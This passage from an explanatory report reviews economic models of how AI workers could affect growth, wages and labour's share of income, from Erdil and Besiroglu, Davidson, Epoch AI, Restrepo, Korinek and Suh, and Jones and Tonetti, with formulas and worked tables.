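Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this kind of workforce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. The hardware that trained the model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he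 asks readers to picture 50 million such geniuses and writes that AI of this kind could be one or two years away, or considerably further off.

Amodei supports the idea of a vast AI workforce more firmly than the forecast of 30 percent growth. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but he is only "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented economic growth, because economies involve many human constraints. He expects other shortages to limit the value of extra intelligence, at least at first, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

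These writers did not work independently. Karnofsky prompted Davidson's investigation and relies on its results, and Open Philanthropy also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

### Three steps from copying to acceleration

The first step is that output depends on both capital and labour. Suppose labour's share of output is 0.6, so that

Y = A K^0.4 L^0.6

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Hold capital and technology fixed. A workforce that grows by 1 percent a year then adds 0.6 percent a year to output. A workforce that doubles every year multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, which is growth of 52 percent a year.

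Growth of 52 percent could not last with fixed capital. After ten years there would be 1,024 times as many workers with the same machines and buildings. The formula puts output at 64 times its starting level, so each worker would produce only a sixteenth as much as before, and at some point another copy would no longer earn back the cost of its hardware. Even that is too generous, because the formula lets extra workers make up for missing machines without limit. It assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/Y = 0.4/K + 0.6/L, with all quantities measured relative to their starting values, and growth soon runs out:

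| Years of doubling | Workers | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 2.5 |

With σ at 0.5, no number of workers can raise output above 2.5 times its starting level unless capital grows too.

The second step lets the economy invest in AI workers and capital together. Doubling both doubles output, as a second bakery with its own baker doubles the bread. The next round of investment is then twice as large and brings the same percentage return, so growth can continue at a steady rate without any new ideas. The rate depends on how much people save and what an AI worker costs.

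Erdil and Besiroglu calculate when this kind of growth passes 30 percent a year. They use a labour share of 0.7 and ignore wear and tear. Their condition implies a growth rate of

g = 30% × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and c is the cost in dollars of hardware and electricity for an AI that does one person's work. They put c at about $15,000, on the assumption that the AI needs as much computation as a human brain, which they take to be 10^15 operations a second. With 20 percent of output going into investment, a normal rate for Western countries, growth comes to 30 percent.

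The result is very sensitive to that cost. If the AI needs ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates for the brain, growth is only 6 percent. If every AI worker also needs a $100,000 industrial robot, growth is about 7 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would lower c to $3,750 and raise growth to 79 percent after five years. They note that a rush to buy chips could push prices up, and they do not strongly endorse the numbers.

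Critics can also object that doubling the number of workers and factories makes an economy bigger without making anyone better off. In a human economy, twice as many people would consume the extra output, but AI workers don't buy food or housing, so the existing population would have to consume much more per head. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder to reach if AI could not speed up research. But they argue that output would be many times larger if everyone lived as the richest people in their country do now, which would need no new technology.

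The third step adds ideas, because AI workers can do research and the number of researchers therefore grows with the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/β, the ratio in the Jones equation that links research effort to progress, at 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, each doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent (2^0.32). If workers, machines and research all double, output rises to 2.5 times its old level. The extra output funds a proportionally larger round of investment than the one before, so growth speeds up.

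Growth could therefore accelerate even if copying workers and machines brought diminishing returns, as long as the returns from production and ideas add up to more than 1. Ideas contribute 0.32, so production has to contribute more than 0.68, which means that doubling all workers and machines would have to raise output by more than 60 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think real economies are well above this threshold.

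The acceleration would be slow at first. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of the inputs raises the growth rate by a quarter, so it would take about ten doublings to raise growth tenfold through research alone. An early jump to 30 percent growth would therefore have to come mainly from cheap labour, and new ideas would raise growth further afterwards.

In equations like these, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is impossible. Davidson replies that every growth model works only within limits and can still be useful before it reaches them.

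### Train once, run many copies

Because every copy benefits from the same training, a developer can spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on one student. Epoch AI notes in an essay on this advantage that developers use tens of thousands of processors to train a leading model but only a few dozen to run one copy.

Developers can trade training costs against running costs. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. Both methods cost more during training but make the finished model cheaper to run. They can also save on training and let the model reason at greater length, or make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Epoch AI sums up the trade in a formula:

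output ∝ I × T^c

where I is inference compute, the computing power that runs the copies, and T is training compute. The exponent c, which is not the cost c in the growth formula, measures how much running cost a developer can save by training more. Epoch AI estimates that it is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and the same number to run copies of it. If c is 1, doubling the computing power for running the model doubles output, because twice as many copies are working. Doubling the computing power for training also doubles output, because the better model gets more done with each operation. Doubling both therefore quadruples output with only twice the total computing power, whereas an ordinary factory that doubled all its inputs would only double its output.

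In an economy of AI workers, new chips could improve every worker as well as add to their number. This is a second source of increasing returns, besides new ideas. A larger human population can have more ideas, but it does not make each person's education more effective.

The gain has limits. Developers can usually trade computing used for training against computing used to run the model over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that increasing returns do not require a wider range, as long as training and running budgets grow together. But every task needs some minimum amount of computing, so more training eventually stops helping. Prices also matter, since four times as much code may not be worth four times as much money.

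Epoch AI also models an economy in which AI workers make the chips they run on, with half the chips used for training. If the number of chips starts out growing by 50 percent a year, it becomes infinite in the model in just over three years. Because the model leaves out factories, raw materials and wear, it shows how strongly growth would accelerate if nothing else were scarce, but it does not forecast the timing.

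Today's supply of chips is far too small for explosive growth. Epoch AI estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI could already do, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, so even if AI could replace people completely, the number of AI workers would have to double eight or nine times to match it. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on how long that number can keep doubling.

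### Nine objections

In a 2023 review, revised in 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They consider increasing returns from research a relatively strong argument, because models with such returns also explain much of past growth. They find the argument from a fast-growing stock of digital workers less convincing, because the size of that stock depends on uncertain costs, although this argument does not require any new ideas. They have the least confidence in the third argument, that there would be a large one-off gain if AI quickly took over most but not all tasks.

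They also judge how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth once AI can replace people:

| Objection | Main reply | Chance it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains would be so large that limits would need lasting worldwide cooperation | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Built-up land could expand about a hundredfold, and energy use by more | Unlikely |
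| Automation takes many decades | 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible pace, and the last tasks add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People could keep some tasks and output would still rise a great deal | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors in these statistics have not leaned one way | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | The number of AI workers could grow without new ideas | Very unlikely |
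| People prefer human service | This probably applies to 5 to 10 percent of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither made it possible to build workers | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits output | The limits are still far away | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu find slow automation more compelling than most other objections, particularly if general-purpose robots prove hard to build. They also take shortages seriously. Since farming began, growth has sped up about thirtyfold and hit one major obstacle, when population stopped responding to output. From this they derive a 40 percent chance that another obstacle would appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the most likely obstacles are shortages of land, energy or capital, but put the chance that such a shortage prevents explosive growth well below 40 percent. Returns in real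 economies appear to be well above the 0.68 threshold, and a growing stock of AI workers could make growth explosive for some time even if a shortage took hold. The 40 percent estimate is based on only one past obstacle.

Even if each obstacle is unlikely, at least one of the nine might well appear. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the total risk is smaller than it looks because the obstacles tend to be correlated. If highly capable AI workers could get around one shortage, they could probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI able to do most or all work arrives, and that any estimate below 20 percent is unreasonably low.

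Davidson's estimates are lower. In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI could replace all human workers, and the chance of such AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30 percent. He multiplied the two to get an overall chance of more than 10 percent.

Both estimates are far above those of the economists in the most recent long-range survey Davidson could find. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey did not mention advanced AI, and the respondents did not consider themselves leading experts on such forecasts, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if AI could do all work.

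Many people find a growth rate of 30 percent hard to believe because no large economy has come close. China averaged 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, and it was catching up by using technology that richer countries had already developed. Davidson replies that world growth of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent in the early 1900s would have looked just as implausible beforehand. He also says economists have struggled to explain why growth should stay constant. In most models, growth is constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or slows down. Still, he thought in 2021 that the lack of any sign of faster growth in economic data was a good reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within 20 years.

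### If AI can do most tasks but not all

The case for lasting acceleration requires AI to do essentially everything, including research, building more chips and putting new technology to use. If some essential task still needs people, the economy again depends on an input it can't buy more of. Davidson notes that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and that growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading to new tasks.

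The temporary gain could still be very large. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI provides unlimited labour for most tasks, and people do the remaining fraction, f. In terms of the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose a tenth of tasks need people and σ is 0.5. People who used to do the other nine tenths move over, so the remaining tasks get ten times as much labour, and that alone multiplies output by ten. Unlimited supplies of everything else multiply it by ten again, for a hundredfold gain. Other values give very different results:

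| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 400 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 8 | 16 | 128 |

Such a gain counts as explosive growth only if it arrives quickly enough. To average 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold gain in output would have to come in less than 18 years, and an eightfold gain within eight. The gains also arrive late, so an economy could automate a great deal of work before growth looked unusual. At σ = 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by four, and so does raising the automated share from 90 to 95 percent.

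The largest figures deserve little confidence. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, but σ in their formula measures how easily one task replaces another. They also assume unlimited AI labour. If AI added only nine times the labour that people now provide for each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. And they assume that people who leave automated jobs can do the remaining ones equally well, but an accountant who lost their job could not, for example, perform surgery. Once AI had taken over every task it could do, output would remain at its new level, but further growth would depend on how fast people could improve the remaining work.

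## The case that labour supply would follow computing power instead of population

As long as people have to do some essential task, the size of the economy depends on how many people there are. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that this dependence would end. In his model, computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough computing power. In the long run, the economy grows as fast as computing power does, and population has almost no effect on growth.

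### Adding people and computers together

Restrepo measures how much of any kind of work gets done as

X = L + Q/α

with these symbols:

- X is the amount of work done.
- L is the number of people doing it.
- Q is the computing power devoted to it.
- α is the computing power that replaces one unit of human labour.

A low α means that the work takes little computing power, and an infinite α means that no amount is enough. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence as the knowledge that makes α finite for every kind of valuable work. Firms could then automate any of that work, but they might still leave some jobs to people and use the computing power where it earns more.

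Take an economy with 100 people, 1,000 units of computing power and a single kind of work, for which α is 5. The computers supply 1,000/5 = 200 worker-equivalents, so the total is 300 and people do a third of the work. If computing power doubles every year while the population stays the same, the human share shrinks quickly:

| Year | Computing power | Worker-equivalents from computers | Total, with 100 people | Human share |
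|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 33% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 800 | 900 | 11% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 3,200 | 3,300 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 6,400 | 6,500 | 1.5% |

Total labour grows by 67 percent in the first year and 97 percent in the fifth, so its growth rate approaches that of computing power. If half the people stopped working at the start, the economy would lose 17 percent of its labour. If they stopped after five years, it would lose less than 1 percent, which is why Restrepo titled his paper "We Won't Be Missed".

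Better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware. If α fell from 5 to 2.5 in the fifth year, the same computers would do the work of 12,800 people.

### Essential and inessential work

Restrepo divides the work an economy needs into two groups. He calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work, or its value, also grows without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and doing science. "Supplementary" work can stay at a fixed level, without becoming ever more valuable, while the rest of the economy expands. He suggests that this group includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

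Restrepo concludes that computers would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, which seems to conflict with comparative advantage. That principle suggests that people and computers should each specialise in what they do relatively well. Suppose computers write all the software and people grow all the food. If computing power doubles every year while the harvest stays the same, an extra meal soon becomes worth far more than an extra program, so the economy gains by moving some computing power into farming. The same applies to every essential task that still depends on people alone.

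Once computers work in all the essential tasks, each person's contribution equals the computing power that they free for other uses. If all work is essential, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + computing power needed to replace all the people)

where A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds. The second term stays fixed while Q grows, so output ends up growing at the same rate as Q. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds another limited amount, which doesn't change the growth rate.

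By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. If capacity kept growing at that rate in an economy like the one he models, output would also grow by 29 percent a year, just short of explosive growth.

Research done by computers would add to this. Restrepo uses a version of the Jones equation with the duplication parameter λ set to 1, and finds that output grows at

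g = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β is idea difficulty. With Jones's estimate of β ≈ 3 and computing power growing by 30 percent a year, output grows by 40 percent, of which 10 points come from better technology. Growth continues even if the population shrinks, so Jones's Empty Planet result no longer applies.

### The ceiling on wages

No firm would pay a worker more than it costs to rent the computing power that could do the same job. If the job takes five units of computing power (α = 5) and each unit rents for $20,000 a year, the limit is $100,000 a year. If the rent falls to $10,000, the limit falls to $50,000.

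In Restrepo's model, the rental price eventually stops falling. As long as some essential tasks still depend on people, extra computing power has to go into tasks where it is already plentiful, and each unit earns less. Once computers can expand every essential task together, each extra unit adds the same amount of output, A, and the rental price settles at A. If the price settled at $8,000, the ceiling would stay at $40,000 as long as α did not change.

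In Hanson's model, unlike Restrepo's, wages keep falling along with computer prices, because machine workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they use. Restrepo's model has no separate factories. Its measure of computing power, Q, can include the energy that computers use for physical work, which may be much more than office work requires.

People would do the tasks in which they save the most computing power. Someone who could either keep accounts (α = 5) or negotiate contracts (α = 50) would choose to negotiate, because the ceiling on their pay would be ten times as high. Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody automates would earn less than their ceiling, because a firm would replace them if their pay reached it.

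Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and he expects such jobs to offer continuity without rising pay. Fortune (2026) reported his argument as the stronger claim that most human work won't be automated.

Because wages stop rising while output keeps growing, labour's share of income falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. This could take a long time. Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18, so capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match eight billion brains.

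Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that labour's falling share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They think further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrial countries they studied. But their data come from economies that needed human workers, so the data can't show what would happen to wages in an economy that could run without them.

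Wages can also rise in Restrepo's model, because the ceiling on them levels off only if technology stops advancing. His equation for output with automated research implies that the productivity of each worker and each unit of computing power grows at the rate g_Q/β. In the example with 30 percent growth in computing power, wages would rise by 10 percent a year while output rose by 40 percent. Workers would quickly become richer, although labour's share would still disappear.

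### Whether workers as a group would gain

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, use the old methods and earn their old wages.

The argument works only if the zone needs nothing scarce except labour. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone that also needed land would have to outbid AI companies for it. In their published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already use computers, so they could lose from full automation even if they ended up better off than workers who had never had a computer.

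Individual workers could lose badly whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to find other work. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can automate a whole occupation at once. Workers in that occupation may have earned high wages until then because theirs was the last skill that firms couldn't automate.

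### If there is no hardest task

Restrepo's list of tasks is finite, so one of them has the highest α, and enough computing power will eventually cover it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also consider the possibility that human work has no upper limit of complexity. They divide jobs into small mental steps and rank the steps by how much computation a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex steps.

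If task complexity has an upper limit, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse to what a unit of capital earns. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years because people who lose their tasks crowd into the few that remain. In another example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages start to fall sharply when machines can do 83 percent of tasks, and drop by about 85 percent.

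If complexity has no limit, people always have some work left, and wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, while investment provides more machines for them to work with. In the long run, with the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these results:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wages |
|---|---|
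| Up to 9% | Grow at twice the rate of automation |
| 9% to 18% | Grow, but more slowly the faster automation proceeds |
| Over 18% | Fall to what a unit of capital earns |

In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages grow by about 2 percent a year. Computing power could be growing much faster than that, but if harder and harder tasks keep turning up, economic growth follows the pace at which machines learn to do them, which may be far slower.

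Korinek and Suh chose these distributions of task complexity to illustrate the possibilities, and nobody has measured the real one. Their 20-year and five-year scenarios come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The results also change if production needs an input in fixed supply. When 10 percent of income goes to minerals, wages peak after about ten years even if task complexity has no limit, and growth eventually stops. If a society reserved some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, wages could keep rising, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible.

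### Who pays for artificial labour

Restrepo's model assumes a growth rate for computing power, but in practice someone has to pay for that growth. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, draft, October 2026) treats artificial labour as a third input beside human labour and physical capital. It does the work of a person, but investors can own it and build more of it, as they can with a machine.

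Part of the money for that investment comes from workers' savings, which automation may reduce. Edhan and Hellman therefore ask when automation can pay for itself. They call this point "breakaway", and an economy reaches it when

savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ cost of maintaining and extending automation

Suppose output is 100, with 40 going to workers and 60 to the owners of machines and artificial labour. Owners save 40 percent of their income, or 24, and workers save 10 percent, or 4. If automation needs 27 a year in investment, it still depends on workers' savings. If the owners' income rises to 70 at the workers' expense, owners save 28 and automation can pay for itself. This would hold even if output fell to 98, as long as owners still received 70. An economy can therefore reach breakaway without becoming more productive, and while people still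 do many of its tasks.

More artificial labour can raise or lower what people earn, depending on the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour. With other inputs fixed, more artificial labour reduces human income if this elasticity is above 1 divided by capital's share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has the same threshold for wages and puts it at about 3. It also finds that labour's share of income falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, so workers earn more in total but receive a smaller share of output when the elasticity is between 1 and about 3. Restrepo's formula assumes an infinite elasticity in automated work, because α units of computing power replace a worker exactly.

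Edhan and Hellman also show why jobs might disappear later than tasks. If each job has five essential tasks, and tasks are automated independently of one another, then 41 percent of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90 percent of all tasks. When machines can do 99 percent of tasks, 5 percent of jobs still need a person. Total labour income could shrink towards zero even if pay in the remaining jobs did not fall.

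The model assumes fixed saving rates for each kind of income, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. The model identifies a condition that Restrepo's economy would have to meet on the way to its long-run state, but does not predict when that would happen.

### If AI workers help to make the chips

Restrepo says that automated research would speed up growth without making it explosive, because explosive growth would require computing power to grow explosively too. But his equations can produce explosive growth if AI workers help to build computers. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on hardware and research is automated, each round of investment buys proportionally more computing power than the last, and growth accelerates as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. His result therefore depends on fixing the growth of computing power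 in advance.

Computing power could also grow more slowly than he assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in what a dollar buys in microprocessors fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. The chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If chips stopped getting better or cheaper, computing power could grow only through higher spending. That spending could outgrow the rest of the economy for a while, but not once it made up most of the economy.

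*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models AI as something that workers produce. In the model, labour moves into making AI as AI improves. During this transition, pay rises relative to everyone else's for workers whose skills are needed both to build AI and to work alongside it. Restrepo's model leaves this out because, in it, computing power arrives without anyone having to make it.

### Work that computing power may not replace

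Restrepo also assumes that α is finite for every valuable task. He answers the objection that some jobs need a human touch by arguing that enough computing power could make up for its absence. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, has perfect knowledge of its patient and is available at any hour. He doubts that many patients would insist on a person, though some might still prefer one.

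Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of athletes, whom a faster machine could not replace because people watch sport to see other people struggle and achieve something. They also show that Restrepo's conclusion about growth holds under a weaker assumption. If AI can do a set of tasks sufficient for output to keep growing, the economy could grow without limit even if athletes remained human.

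Restrepo's conclusion about growth therefore fails only if an essential task has an infinite α, or if production needs something scarce that no amount of work can replace, such as certain minerals. He says his lists of essential and supplementary work are only illustrations, and that the boundary between the two will depend on what people want in the future.

A finite α can also be very large. If one essential task had an α of 5 million instead of 5, replacing a worker in that task would take a million times as much computing power, or about 20 more doublings. At one doubling a year, the economy could still need people to do that task for two more decades.

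## The case that tasks left to people would hold growth back

Restrepo's result applies to an economy in which computers already do some of every essential task. Other economists focus on the decades before that, when machines do some tasks far better than people and can't do others at all. They call a task a weak link if production needs it and it improves more slowly than the rest, because it then limits output. For example, the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 because its rubber seals leaked in cold weather, and better engines would not have saved it. On this view, even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise output only modestly while people still had to do part of the work.

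### When one task becomes free

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Their model divides production into many tasks, and machines take over a growing share of them. The tasks are complements (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1), so more of one raises the value of the others. When machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts towards the tasks that improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A barber serves about as many customers a day as a century ago, so haircuts have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

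With two tasks of equal weight and σ = 0.5, output is

1/Y = 0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task, relative to their starting values. Suppose machines do the first task and keep producing more of it, while people do the second and the amount stays at 1:

| Amount of the first task | Output | Share of spending on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
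| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% |

The first tenfold increase in the first task raises output by 82 percent, and the next adds only 9 percent. No amount of the first task can more than double output, because 0.5/X₂ stays at 0.5. The price of the first task also falls faster than its quantity rises, so almost all spending eventually goes to the task that people do.

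Computers are the closest real example. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American businesses' income going to computers rose from around 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent as computing power kept multiplying. A σ below 1 predicts the fall. The earlier rise fits less well, since computers were getting cheaper then too, although businesses were also finding new uses for them.

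### Infinite software

Jones uses the same logic to ask what would happen if AI made software unlimited and free. If a set of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy, an unlimited supply of those tasks multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. The formula gives these multiples for larger shares:

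| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, but they treat these as upper limits on σ because the studies also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. In their view, this switching makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

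About two thirds of American output goes to labour. If half of that pays for cognitive work, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3. Spread over ten years, that would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth, and the extra growth would then stop. In another of Jones's examples, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That implies a σ of 0.2; at σ = 0.5, output would double. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's example, describes it on his blog, Conversable Economist.

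The calculation assumes that the people whose work AI takes over add nothing to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula assumes they move to those tasks, which is why it gives a hundredfold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks at σ = 0.5, while Jones's formula gives a tenfold gain. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, moving everyone to the remaining tasks would raise the gain from 20 percent to almost 80 percent. Only some of them could retrain, so the real gain would probably fall between those two figures.

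### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti examined how much automation contributed to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for extra labour and capital. They studied American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017.

In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task much faster than people would have. They write this as

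productivity growth = b + capital's share of income × gap

where b is people's own improvement at individual tasks plus miscellaneous other gains, and the gap is how much faster machines improve than people.

Measuring the gap requires knowing how quickly firms automated tasks, which the official data do not show. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. They call this step "heroic". The estimated share of tasks automated in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

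As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, which makes labour as a whole more productive. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year raises labour's productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent. The official measure, which already excludes the effect of more schooling, rose 2.3 percent, so b is −0.1 percent. Since b is close to zero, nearly all of the 1.2 percent growth in total productivity must have come from machines. With capital earning 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

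Jones and Tonetti then calculate how much growth the economy would have lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks at the start of the period, while the machines they already used went on improving:

| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people (points per year) | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
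| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are minimum estimates. They assume that firms automate the tasks with above-average labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti base this assumption on an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines. Private business loses more than most of its parts mainly because its freeze starts in 1950 instead of 1987, which gives the losses longer to build up.

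If the 87 percent figure is right, improving machines at a fixed list of tasks would have done little for American living standards. Growth would have come from using machines for more tasks, as the weak-link theory predicts. But the figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the machines' minimum lead over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and in software it falls below zero.

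### Simulations of the next decades

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Ideas improve machines and, to a lesser extent, people. Research uses part of the economy's output, so automating the production of goods also automates the production of ideas. They set λ = 1 and β = 3 in the Jones equation, and assume population growth of 1 percent a year and investment of 20 percent of output. They also assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection.

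They run the model at two speeds. In one, machines improve as fast as they have in private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Each speed has three possible endings, depending on whether people always keep some tasks, machines eventually do everything, or the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Income per person grows as follows:

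| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If people always keep 3% of tasks | Eventually falls to 0.5% | Eventually falls to 0.5% |
| If the human share shrinks towards zero | Slowly approaches 19% | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |
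| If machines eventually do everything | Explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

At the slower speed, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three endings look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from early growth figures which one the economy was heading for. At the faster speed, growth in 2040 is only a third of the 30 percent that counts as explosive growth. The American economy still grows by about 2 percent a year, so the faster path could only start later than in the model.

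The three outcomes differ in how income is split between capital and workers. If people always keep some tasks, machines become so plentiful that capital's share falls to zero and nearly all income goes to workers, the reverse of Restrepo's result. If machines do every task, capital's share rises to 100 percent. In the middle case, it settles at around 36 percent, close to its historical average.

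Growth approaches 19 percent a year in the middle case because of a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself through investment and new ideas. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth per person is

g = Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. At the private-business speed Φ is 0.95, so g is 0.95 × 1/0.05, or 19 percent. If Φ were 0.9, growth would settle at 9 percent, and above 1 it would explode, as it does at the computer-industry speed, where Φ is 2.06. Historical data can't fix Φ closely enough to choose between these outcomes.

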